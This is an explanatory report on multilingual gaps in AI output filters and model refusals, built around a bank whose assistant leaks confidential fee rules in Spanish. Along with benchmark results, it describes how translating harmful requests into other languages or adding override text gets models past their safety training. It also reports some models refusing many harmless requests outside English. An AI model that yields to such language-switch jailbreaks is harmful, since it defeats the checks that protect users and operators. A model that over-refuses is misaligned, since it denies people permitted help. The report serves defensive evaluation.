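
### Settings that leave coverage off

A filter's documentation may list a language that the filter doesn't cover in the bank's application, because wider coverage is often optional.

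AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gave Classic, the tier that covers fewer languages, as the default for content filters and denied topics. The grounding checks also use Classic if the developer doesn't specify a tier. AWS warns that each update replaces the whole configuration of these checks, so an engineer who changes only a threshold and leaves out the tier setting puts them back on Classic. That would cut the number of listed languages from 84 to 3.

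The Standard tier also requires cross-Region inference, which lets AWS send text to data centres in other regions for checking. A bank with rules about where customer data may go might have to refuse this and stay on Classic. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the tiers are available in 25 regions, but the Standard grounding checks are available in only 11. Elsewhere, requests for them return an error, so the developer finds out. Staying on Classic would also weaken the bank's protection in English, because only Standard detects prompt leakage, which would expose the bank's waiver rules.

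Model Armor has a multi-language setting that the developer must switch on, either for each request or once in a template, the stored configuration that an application uses. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* lists it as an optional step. Software between the application and the filter can drop the per-request setting. According to Bifrost's *Google Model Armor*, the setting isn't passed on by Bifrost's gateway, a program that passes an application's traffic to models and filters. Users of the gateway therefore have to switch the setting on in the template.

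With the setting on, Model Armor detects the language of a text unless the application states one. Until February 2026, it compared the stated language with the detected one and skipped the text if they differed, according to Google Cloud's release notes. If the bank had labelled every reply as English, a Spanish reply would have gone unchecked. The service now accepts the label without detecting the language, according to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*. Google doesn't describe what happens to Spanish text labelled as English, but its notes mention a translation step for non-English requests, which a mislabelled reply might not go through. The bank should leave the language of replies unstated, since a label is most likely to be wrong when the model switches languages.

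In some places the setting isn't available. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists 21 locations, 8 of which have no multi-language detection when a customer requires its data to stay within a jurisdiction. These include the locations in Japan, India and Brazil, where many applications reply mostly in languages other than English. Since August 2026, customers have been able to apply the restriction only to stored data and not to data Google is processing, which makes the missing features available. As with Bedrock, the bank may have to choose between keeping its data in one place and checking more languages.

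Azure's text moderation needs no such switch because it detects the language automatically. Automatic detection doesn't make the filter more accurate in the language it detects.

### The bank's table

Suppose the bank now runs three filters: its eight-word match, its guard model and a personal-data detector from another vendor. The entries below are invented. "Measured" means the bank's staff tested the filter on their own replies. "Tuned" and "tested" are the makers' claims, and "no claim" means the maker doesn't mention the language. "Cannot match" means the filter's method can't find translations.

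| Filter | What it looks for | English | Spanish | Polish | Hindi | Romanised Hindi | Any other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-word match | fee rules | measured | cannot match | cannot match | cannot match | cannot match | cannot match |
| Guard model | fee rules | measured | tuned | no claim | tested | no claim | no claim |
| Personal-data detector | customers' details | tuned | tuned | tuned | tested | no claim | no claim |

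To find the gaps, staff should take one kind of forbidden content at a time and look only at the filters that search for it. For that content,

gap = languages the model can write − languages covered by at least one of those filters.

Only the first two rows apply to the fee rules. Polish, romanised Hindi and "any other language" have nothing better than "no claim" in either row, so these languages make up the gap. The "tuned" entry in the Polish column is for a detector that looks for names and addresses, so it doesn't mean the fee rules are covered in Polish. For customers' details, Polish is covered and the gap is smaller.

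The guard may work quite well in Polish, but "no claim" means that the bank has no evidence either way. The Spanish entry is weaker than it looks, because the maker did not tune the guard for fee rules. If the bank counted only what its staff had measured, every language except English would be in the gap.

The last column can hide many languages. Suppose the model can write 110 languages and script variants, and the bank replaces its guard with Bedrock's denied topics. If all the entries in AWS's lists are among those 110, the Classic tier would leave 107 in the gap and the Standard tier would leave 10, so changing that one setting from Classic to Standard would remove 97 from the gap.

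For each language in the gap, the bank can either stop its assistant from replying in that language or test the filters in it. The bank also needs to test the filters in Spanish and Hindi if it plans to offer them, but an untested filter is hardest to justify for the languages in the gap.

Each entry also needs a date, a source and the version of the filter. When AWS launched the Standard tier, it advertised up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025), well short of the current lists. "Measured" entries go out of date as well. In September 2026 Google made a new version of Model Armor's filters the stable one in most regions, and templates set to follow the stable version moved to it automatically. If a team using such a template had measured recall on the old version, its table would then have described a filter it no longer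 ran, even though the team had changed nothing.

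## How large the gap is in current guard models and moderation services

Vendors' language lists don't include recall, so the bank has to look for it in third-party tests. Five recent tests measured guards in more than one language, but only one included a commercial moderation service, OpenAI's. The bank therefore can't use these tests to judge Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's filters.

### Judging replies compared with judging requests

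An output filter judges replies, but researchers often test guards on users' requests. *ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares guards' performance on requests and replies, using a test set named BabelSafe. Language models wrote texts that break or respect rules taken from 17 laws, bills and guidelines on AI, including the EU AI Act. They wrote directly in each of 13 language settings, so nothing in the set is a translation. The settings include English, Arabic, Japanese and Turkish, and count Canadian French separately from French.

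Some of the requests break a rule fairly openly, while others disguise the same intent as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. The replies answer the disguised requests. A harmful reply breaks the rule in measured language, while a harmless one discusses the topic and then moves to something lawful, without an obvious refusal.

Each cell below gives recall and then the false-positive rate, both as percentages for all languages combined.

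| Guard | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 35 / 19 | 21 / 10 | 2 / 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46 / 46 | 47 / 45 | 45 / 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30 / 4 | 16 / 1 | 3 / 13 |
| PolyGuard | 67 / 22 | 21 / 2 | 24 / 17 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59 / 16 | 14 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 48 / 12 | 5 / 2 | 4 / 0 |
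| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44 / 6 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94 / 27 | 72 / 0 | 44 / 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The strongest of the eleven was gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard model that takes a written policy as input along with the text. It caught 94% of the simple harmful requests. Disguising the requests lowered that to 72%, and it caught only 44% of the harmful replies. Because the replies answer the disguised requests, it is fairer to compare the 44% with 72% than with 94%. Llama Guard 3 1B had similar recall on replies, but it was no better than guessing because it flagged about 45% of everything, harmful or not.

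For most of the other guards, nearly all the drop in detection occurred when requests were disguised. PolyGuard, for example, caught 67% of simple requests, 21% of disguised ones and 24% of replies. These guards seem to have relied on openly harmful wording, which a reply is less likely to contain.

Zhao and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-safeguard an advantage by supplying the relevant rule with each text. Most of the other guards can't take a rule, so they judged by their own fixed categories. OpenAI's Moderation service has no category for breaches of AI regulation, which probably explains why it caught only 1% of them.

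People also found some of the replies hard to label. Individual annotators agreed with the set's labels on 88% of simple requests but only 73% of replies. The majority view of ten annotators raised agreement on replies to 83%. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be due to doubtful labels, but not enough to explain recall of 2% or 3%.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the guards on two existing test sets that contain both requests and replies. They reported F1, a single score that falls with every missed item and every false alarm:

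F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0. All eleven guards scored lower on replies than on requests in the first set, and nine of the eleven did in the second. PolyGuard, for example, fell from 0.89 to 0.57 on the first set. Part of the drop may come from the mix of items, since F1 falls when harmful items are rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

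Low recall across 13 languages does not by itself show a language gap, because recall may be just as low in English. Zhao and colleagues reported scores by language only for their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, which they had trained on requests in all 13. On disguised requests, its F1 was 0.92 in English and between 0.88 and 0.93 in the other languages. On replies, it was 0.66 in English and between 0.62 and 0.68 in the others. This guard therefore did much worse on replies than on requests in every language, but its scores varied little between languages. The eleven existing guards had no such training, so their language gap could be larger.

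### African languages compared with English

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared existing guards in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, but only on requests. Each language had about 1,000 test requests. A language model wrote both harmless and harmful requests in English for each of a range of local situations. For example, a situation about fraudsters who pose as a refugee agency led to a harmless question about registering a charity and a harmful request for help with the fraud. Native speakers labelled the requests and checked the machine translations. The guards then judged each request in English and in translation.

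Azime and colleagues used weighted F1, which averages a guard's scores for recognising harmful and harmless requests. With about equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the specialised guards scored 53.1% or less in the African languages.

The guards that recognised harm more reliably often had larger gaps between English and the African languages. A guard that does badly in English has little room to do worse in other languages, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a guard works well.

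Llama Guard models and WildGuard, another open guard model, tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guards, including PolyGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, more often flagged harmless ones. PolyGuard had also flagged most of the harmless cases in the eleven-language hate-speech test. If the bank replaced Llama Guard with PolyGuard, it would probably catch more harmful content in these languages but also block more ordinary replies.

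*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that included the assistant's replies, which is closer to what an output filter checks. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals in six African countries wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation in which the assistant follows the policy and one in which it breaks it. Google Translate put the policies and conversations into ten African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any pair in which either translation failed an automatic quality check, which left 2,307 test items. Native speakers checked small samples in only four of the languages.

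The table gives F1 out of 100 for eight guards in three settings.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
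| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

If half the conversations break their policy, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 66.7. Only four guards beat that in English. The same four beat it when the conversation was in an African language and the policy in English, but two of them only barely did, and even the best guard lost 12 points. This middle setting is the closest to the bank's, because the bank's staff wrote their category in English.

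PolyGuard's score barely changed, but it was low to begin with. Most models missed more violations outside English, while PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the most in English. CultureGuard's F1 still fell by 17 points or more in the other settings, so its false alarms must have risen sharply.

The English and African-language sets do not contain exactly the same conversations, so small differences between columns mean little. The averages over ten languages also combine widely different error rates. With an English policy, models misjudged about 19% of conversations in Swahili and 41% in Ewe.

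### General-purpose models as filters

Abdullahi and colleagues also gave the policies and conversations to seven general-purpose models, which scored between 94 and 99 in English and between 69 and 88 on African-language conversations with English policies. Six of the eight specialised guards scored lower than all seven models in English, and five of the eight scored lower than all seven on the African-language conversations. Azime and colleagues likewise found that commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds than the guards.

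A company could use such a model as its output filter, but the provider's safeguards may stop the model from judging harmful text. Azime and colleagues encountered this problem when they used three models to judge other models' replies. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times. When the user's request was harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash still returned no verdict in 5% of English cases and 36% of African-language cases. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict in 63% and 71%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned a verdict.

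F1 scores don't include these failures, but an application still has to handle them. It can fail open, releasing the reply unchecked, or fail closed, treating the missing verdict as a flag. In this test, failing closed with Gemini would have added no false alarms, because Gemini returned a verdict on every reply to a harmless request. Failing closed with Claude would have held back 3% of the replies to harmless requests in English and 11% in African languages.

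### Translating only the request

The tests so far changed the language of the text that the guard had to judge, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, changed only the language of the text around it. They studied guards for agents. Agents are language models that use software tools to act, for example to send an email or make a payment. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action, and decides whether to block the action.

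The LinguaGuardBench test set contains 1,220 steps from 58 English requests, and 352 of the steps are unsafe. Only the requests were translated, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Everything else stayed the same, including the agent's own English text, so the correct verdict on each step did not change.

A guard may also change its verdict for no good reason, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a placebo. This was the original English request with a space added at the end and double spaces reduced to single ones. A guard has no reason to decide differently after such an edit, so the share of verdicts that change measures its own instability. They subtracted this from the share that changed after translation:

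effect of translation = verdicts changed after translation − verdicts changed after placebo

TS-Guard, a guard trained for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% after the placebo, which changed only the spaces. The effect of translation was therefore 4.8 points, and it would have looked almost twice as large without the placebo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts after the placebo.

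Rewording the requests in English, with typing errors, casual phrasing and other styles, provided a second check. It changed no general-purpose model's verdicts by more than 1.4 points above its placebo. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard that reacted to either.

Across the 19 guards, recall fell significantly only in those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught just 54% of unsafe steps in English, lost 3.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the language. Several open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless steps, by up to 5 points. The frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, changed by about a point at most, though only Gemini ran in all five languages. The other two ran in German, French and Turkish.

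Model size may not be the cause. Several of the mid-sized models blocked about a third of harmless steps in English and caught every unsafe one. A guard that blocks this readily can become slightly less strict and still miss nothing. Qwen 3.5 4B was among the smallest models, but it flagged 37% of harmless steps and lost no recall in any language. This explanation fits the frontier models less well, since Gemini caught 98% of unsafe steps and flagged only 1% of harmless ones.

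The four guards built specifically for agents changed their verdicts most often, though not always for the worse. ShieldAgent changed about 12% of its verdicts in two of the languages, but its false-positive rate fell by 4 to 8 points in every language.

A few requests caused most of the changes. When one request for a hotel recommendation was in Turkish, the share of the agent's 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treated 589 agent runs as independent although the runs came from only 58 requests.

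Demirkiran and Ernstberger also looked at where the verdicts changed. In about 60% of steps, the agent's earlier text repeated the request in English. Some guards, including TS-Guard, changed more verdicts on these steps, perhaps because the English text seemed to conflict with the translated request. Several of the guards that blocked more harmless steps changed more verdicts on the steps without this repetition, possibly because they treated the foreign language itself as a sign of risk. The researchers had expected the second pattern but proposed the explanation for the first after seeing the data.

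Gemini avoided both problems because it did not use the request. Removing the request did not change its verdict on any step. It could decide from the agent's English text alone, so its stability here does not show that it can judge a reply in Turkish or Amharic.

### The language of the written policy

A guard that reads a written policy has to understand both the policy and the conversation. The last two columns of the table from Abdullahi and colleagues differ only in the policy's language. Five of the eight guards did worse when the policy was in an African language too, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B fell by almost 30 points. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard did better, by about 8 and 12 points. In several languages, the policies had translated less well than the conversations, so some guards may have worked from badly translated policies even after the quality check.

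In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three guards for Mozilla.ai, using a policy they prepared in English and Farsi. They wrote 30 questions about seeking asylum, produced a checked Farsi version of each and had three models answer all 60 questions. Each guard then judged every answer twice, once with the English policy and once with the Farsi one. The two policies mean the same thing, so the verdict should not change. An author fluent in Farsi also scored the answers.

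Two of the guards, Glider and FlowJudge, score answers on a five-point scale. Changing the policy's language moved Glider's score by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases, or 43%. FlowJudge's score moved that far in only 3. The third guard, GPT-5-nano, gives a yes-or-no verdict, which changed in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers.

FlowJudge's scores were steady partly because it was lenient. The human rater gave Mistral Small's answers a lower average in Farsi (3.55) than in English (4.10), but FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave them a higher average in Farsi (4.65) than in English (4.20).

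Keeping the policy in English helped some guards and not others. Glider came closer to the human rater with the English policy in five of six comparisons. But with the English policy, GPT-5-nano rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, none of which the human rater rejected. With the Farsi policy, it rejected 3.

GPT-5-nano also sometimes failed to separate the user's question from the model's answer, especially in Farsi. This error is especially serious in an output filter, which may flag a harmless reply because of something the user wrote.

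Pakzad and Nissani ran GPT-5-nano three times but the other two guards only once, and they had no placebo. Some of the changes they counted may therefore be the kind of instability that Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted. One person gave all the human scores. The differences between guards are still large enough to matter, and a bank that translated its policy into Spanish would have to test the guard again.

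### How the results apply to a reply that switches language

Across the tests, a model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages, and strong general-purpose models usually make fewer mistakes than specialised guards. The results for model size are mixed. In LinguaGuardBench, the larger models avoided significant losses of recall. But gpt-oss-safeguard-120B did worse than its 20B version in all three of UbuntuGuard's settings, and ShieldGemma 9B beat ShieldGemma 27B in AfriGuard's African languages.

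The size of the gap also varies widely between tests, mostly because they translated different parts of the conversation. Translating only the request changed error rates by a few points, while translating the whole conversation lowered F1 by 6 to 35 points for most guards. Error rates and F1 are not directly comparable, but a larger loss makes sense when the guard has to find the violation itself in another language.

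The bank's leak has a combination of languages that none of the five tests covers.

| Case | Request | Text to judge | Policy or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 13 language settings | same as request | same as request, if the guard takes a policy |
| Azime and colleagues | English or African language | the request itself | English |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | English or African language | same as request | English or African language |
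| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | English or five others | English | English |
| Pakzad and Nissani | English or Farsi | same as request | English or Farsi |
| The bank's leak | English | Spanish | English |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests come closest to the bank's case, because the guards received a request in one language and other text in another. But the evidence of harm stayed in English in those tests, while in the bank's case it is in Spanish.

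If the bank's guard sees only the reply, the request's language can't affect it, and the gap depends only on how well it judges Spanish. That gap might be small, since Qwen3Guard 8B missed only slightly more in Spanish than in English in the hate-speech test. For a reply in a low-resource language, the losses that Abdullahi and colleagues found are a better guide.

If the guard also reads the request, an English question with a Spanish answer might make it more likely to flag the answer, which would help the bank, or might make its verdict less accurate. In LinguaGuardBench, mismatched languages shifted verdicts in both directions, so the bank can't assume either effect. It could test this by giving its guard the same Spanish reply twice, once after an English request and once after a Spanish one.

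## How far the model's own refusals make up for the filter

A filter's miss rate matters only when the model writes something the filter should have caught, so how good the filter needs to be in a language depends on how often the model complies:

recall needed = 1 − (acceptable leak rate ÷ share of requests the model complies with)

Suppose a company will accept one harmful reply for every 100 harmful requests. If its model complies with 2% of these requests in some language, the filter has to catch half of the harmful replies. If the model complies with 40%, the filter has to catch 97.5%.

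### The 2023 findings

The 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 combined four low-resource languages. In each language alone, GPT-4 complied with 16% to 53% of the 520 requests, averaging 35%. Many of the other replies were not refusals. In two of the languages, about two thirds of all replies were unclear because GPT-4 repeated itself, misread the request or just translated it into English.

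Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 and found a much smaller gap. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. GPT-4's replies were unsafe for about 1% of requests in English, 4% in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones. The last figure rises to 23% if a request counts as successful when it drew an unsafe reply in any of the three low-resource languages, still far below the 79% Yong and colleagues found. The two teams used different requests and languages, and Yong and colleagues translated by machine, so we can't tell from the results which of these differences mattered most.

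Deng and colleagues also repeated their test after adding to each request a widely shared text written to override a model's safety training. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other nine languages. The rate outside English was about 1.4 times the English rate, down from about six times without the added text, because unsafe replies had become much more common in English too.

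*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared these early results with a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It reports no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9%. A small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled the replies, but it did no better than guessing on replies in the BabelSafe test, so the 9% is a rough figure.

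### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe rate of 10% in Thai could mean that the model is weak in general, that the requests are hard to recognise as harmful, that models handle Thai badly, or that a few of the requests were badly translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They ran 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered Deng and colleagues' 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded. Two of the researchers, with help from native speakers in three languages, checked 300 of the grades and agreed with 93% and 97% of the safety verdicts.

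The statistical model they used, item response theory, comes from exam marking, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the language models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

P(safe reply) = σ(a × [(r + d) − (p + l + g)])

- r is the model's general robustness
- d adjusts that robustness for one model in one language
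- p is the prompt's difficulty in English
- l is the language's difficulty, the same for every prompt and model
- g is the gap specific to one prompt in one language
- a measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. In English, d, l and g are all zero.

Suppose an invented model has a robustness of 3, a prompt has a difficulty of 1, a is 1 and d is 0. In English, the chance of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with a difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a specific gap of 2 in that language, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

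The terms can be estimated because every model answers the same prompts in every language. If one model complies with almost everything, its robustness is low. If all the models do worse on most prompts in Thai, the cause is the difficulty of Thai, and if they do worse on only one prompt, that prompt has a gap specific to Thai. One ambiguity remains, because raising the difficulty of Thai by 1 and lowering every gap in Thai by 1 would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and keeping the gaps for those prompts close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small.

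The largest gaps occurred more often on requests about physical crimes, such as theft or weapons, than on requests about discrimination. Some came from mistakes in the test set. In Bengali, for example, a request for help stealing a car had become a question about warming the car up. The judge graded 57% of the replies as unsafe, so a translation error looked like a severe safety failure. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked, even though Deng and colleagues had used native translators. Across the whole set, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps.

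A model can therefore refuse most harmful requests in a language and still answer one that it would refuse in English. In low-resource languages, the model also more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another. A test that sends each request only once can therefore record a refusal for a request the model would answer the next time.

### Models that did worse in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe rate was higher in English than in any of the other nine languages. These included all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of Anthropic's 5. Most of the 22 are the same few models at different settings. When each model is counted once, at its standard setting, 6 of the 16 models had their highest unsafe rate in English.

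The finding matters little in practice for DeepSeek, because its unsafe rate was only about 3% across all languages. Grok's unsafe rate averaged 22% in English and 12% to 15% in the three low-resource languages.

A model can look safe in a language because it doesn't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the open model Aya 101 had an attack success rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. Zhang and colleagues found signs of not understanding the request in 2.2% of Grok's replies. Leaving those replies out changed Grok's unsafe rates by less than a point, and the rate in English was still at least 6 points higher than in each low-resource language.

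Zhang and colleagues could not explain why English was worse. The requests were written in English and may work better in that language, but the researchers think this is unlikely because they found the same pattern in a second test set, built with machine translation. In that set, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Some were not the ones that did worst in English in the first set, and the group included eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from xAI. Whether a model does worst in English may therefore depend on the requests as much as on the model.

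The models were mostly small, cheap versions from 2024 and 2025. A bank might well choose one of these for customer service, but the results may not apply to the larger models the same companies sell.

### Requests that were safe in English

A study published in October 2026 seems to point the other way. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The measure leaves out requests that already drew an unsafe reply in English:

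bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in the other language ÷ requests safe in English

Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The measure is based on the idea that a request the model already answers in English can't be used to show the effect of translation.

The data appear to come from an evaluation by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual testing. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a test with the same numbers of models and languages, and a full report with almost the same title. Welo Data (2026) named Migone as the person who would present it. If this is the same evaluation, the replies date from 2025 at the latest. Commercial software translated the prompts, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader scored more than 210,000 replies.

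Translation software sometimes produces degenerate output, such as repeated phrases or nonsense, and does so more in some languages than in others. Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, which ranked in much the same order for every model. Migone also found that this ranking was confounded with translation quality, so the families that looked least safe may partly be the ones the software translated worst. Differences between models are better evidence, because all ten received the same translations. These differences remained after every control Migone applied.

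The ranking of the models was much less reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same replies in three ways, each accounting differently for English safety, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English, and 27 of those become unsafe in translation, for a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 50 safely, and 12 of those become unsafe, for a rate of 24%. Model B looks better, but its 50 may be the most obviously harmful requests, which are easy to refuse in any language. Suppose Model A also answered those 50 safely in English, and only 8 of them became unsafe in translation. Its rate on those requests would be 16%, compared with Model B's 24%. A published bypass rate that is a few points lower is therefore not a good enough reason for the bank to choose a model.

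### Whether the two studies conflict

A model can do worse in English and still have a substantial bypass rate. The following invented numbers are for 100 requests sent to one model.

| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Unsafe in English | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

This model is unsafe on 30 requests in English and 25 in the other language, so Zhang and colleagues would count it as worse in English. Its bypass rate is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The bypass rate leaves out the 20 requests that became safe in translation, so it can never show that a model is safer outside English.

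Chance also raises the bypass rate. A model that gave unsafe replies to a random 20% of requests in every language, including English, would have a bypass rate of 20% even though switching languages had no effect. Sending the English requests a second time would show how much of the rate was due to chance, as the placebo did for guards in LinguaGuardBench.

An ordinary customer uses one language, so the overall unsafe rate in that language describes the risk. The bypass rate is more relevant for someone who is refused in English and tries again in another language. That person has some chance of success even if the model is safer on average in Polish.

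The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Grok's highest unsafe rate in a low-resource language was 15.4%, and it replied safely in English 78% of the time. Even if all the requests that drew those unsafe replies had been answered safely in English, its bypass rate would have been 15.4 ÷ 78, or about 20%. That is below the lowest mean that Migone reported, although Grok had the highest unsafe rates in Zhang and colleagues' study. Welo Data, which left no requests out, also found unsafe rates up to 25 percentage points higher in low-resource languages than in English.

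The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference between the two ranges. Zhang and colleagues' three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each have tens of millions of speakers, and many of Migone's 78 languages must have far less training text. Machine translation, different models and different graders could explain the rest. Neither range is a good estimate of how a bank's own model behaves in Polish.

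### Newer models and system cards

Two recent tests of open models suggest that models that refuse unsafe requests strongly outside English can also refuse harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English but only 69.5% in the worst of eleven other languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe requests about equally often in all of them, but it also refused 13% to 24% of harmless requests in the other languages, compared with 6% in English, so it was more cautious overall outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found the same trade-off among a wider range of models. Translation made four of them comply with harmful requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as in English, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which refused strongly, also refused 32% to 45% of harmless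 requests. Only a few models handled both harmful and harmless requests well.

A high safety score may also include replies that are neither compliance nor refusal. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a multilingual model that would have scored 96% on a simple safe-or-unsafe test, although only 66% of its replies were refusals and another 30% were confused. As models get better at understanding mixed-language requests, such replies will turn into either refusals or compliance, and Cohere Labs could not predict which. The unclear replies in Yong and colleagues' test raise the same problem, since a better model might have either refused or answered those requests.

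The strongest models in the safety benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had no measurable gap between English and other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, both averaged 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, in English and over four languages including English. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower over the four languages than in English. That slightly understates the gap, because a quarter of the prompts in the combined score are in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, so it averaged 0.49 in the other three languages. DeepSeek's two models scored slightly higher overall than in English, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding.

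A perfect score in four languages doesn't show that a model is safe in a fifth, and developers' own tests have a similar limit. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests, describes minimal differences between these languages in how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests. None of them is a low-resource language. This result is good evidence for a bank whose customers write in French, but weak evidence of how the model would respond if one of them wrote in Yoruba.

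Developers don't rely on refusals alone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a reason for such extra layers, warning that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

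### When only the reply changes language

In nearly all these tests, the whole request was in the other language. Someone can also write to the bank's assistant in English and ask for the answer in Spanish. Most models have had the most safety training in English, so the model will probably refuse a harmful request of this kind about as often as one that asks for an English answer. The filter still has to check a Spanish reply. If the customer writes in Spanish too, the model may also refuse less reliably, so the same change of language can make both the model and the filter fail.

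For harmful content, refusals probably make up for more of the filter's weakness when only the reply is in another language, rather than both the request and the reply. This is inferred from how the tests were built, since none of them compared the two cases. It also assumes that the model recognises the request as one to refuse.

### Content that only the bank considers secret

The overdraft rules do not meet that last condition. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge a list of what a model should refuse: sexual content involving minors, drugs, theft, hacking, hate, violence, fraud, invasions of privacy and unqualified advice on serious medical, legal or financial decisions. Nothing on the list resembles a company's confidential rules. Asking when a bank waives a fee is an ordinary customer-service question, and another bank might publish the answer on its website.

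Refusal training works on features that harmful requests have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too, which suggests that most refusals depend on a shared concept of harm. The sentence about waiving one overdraft fee every 12 months is secret only because this bank decided to keep it secret, and it has none of those features in any language.

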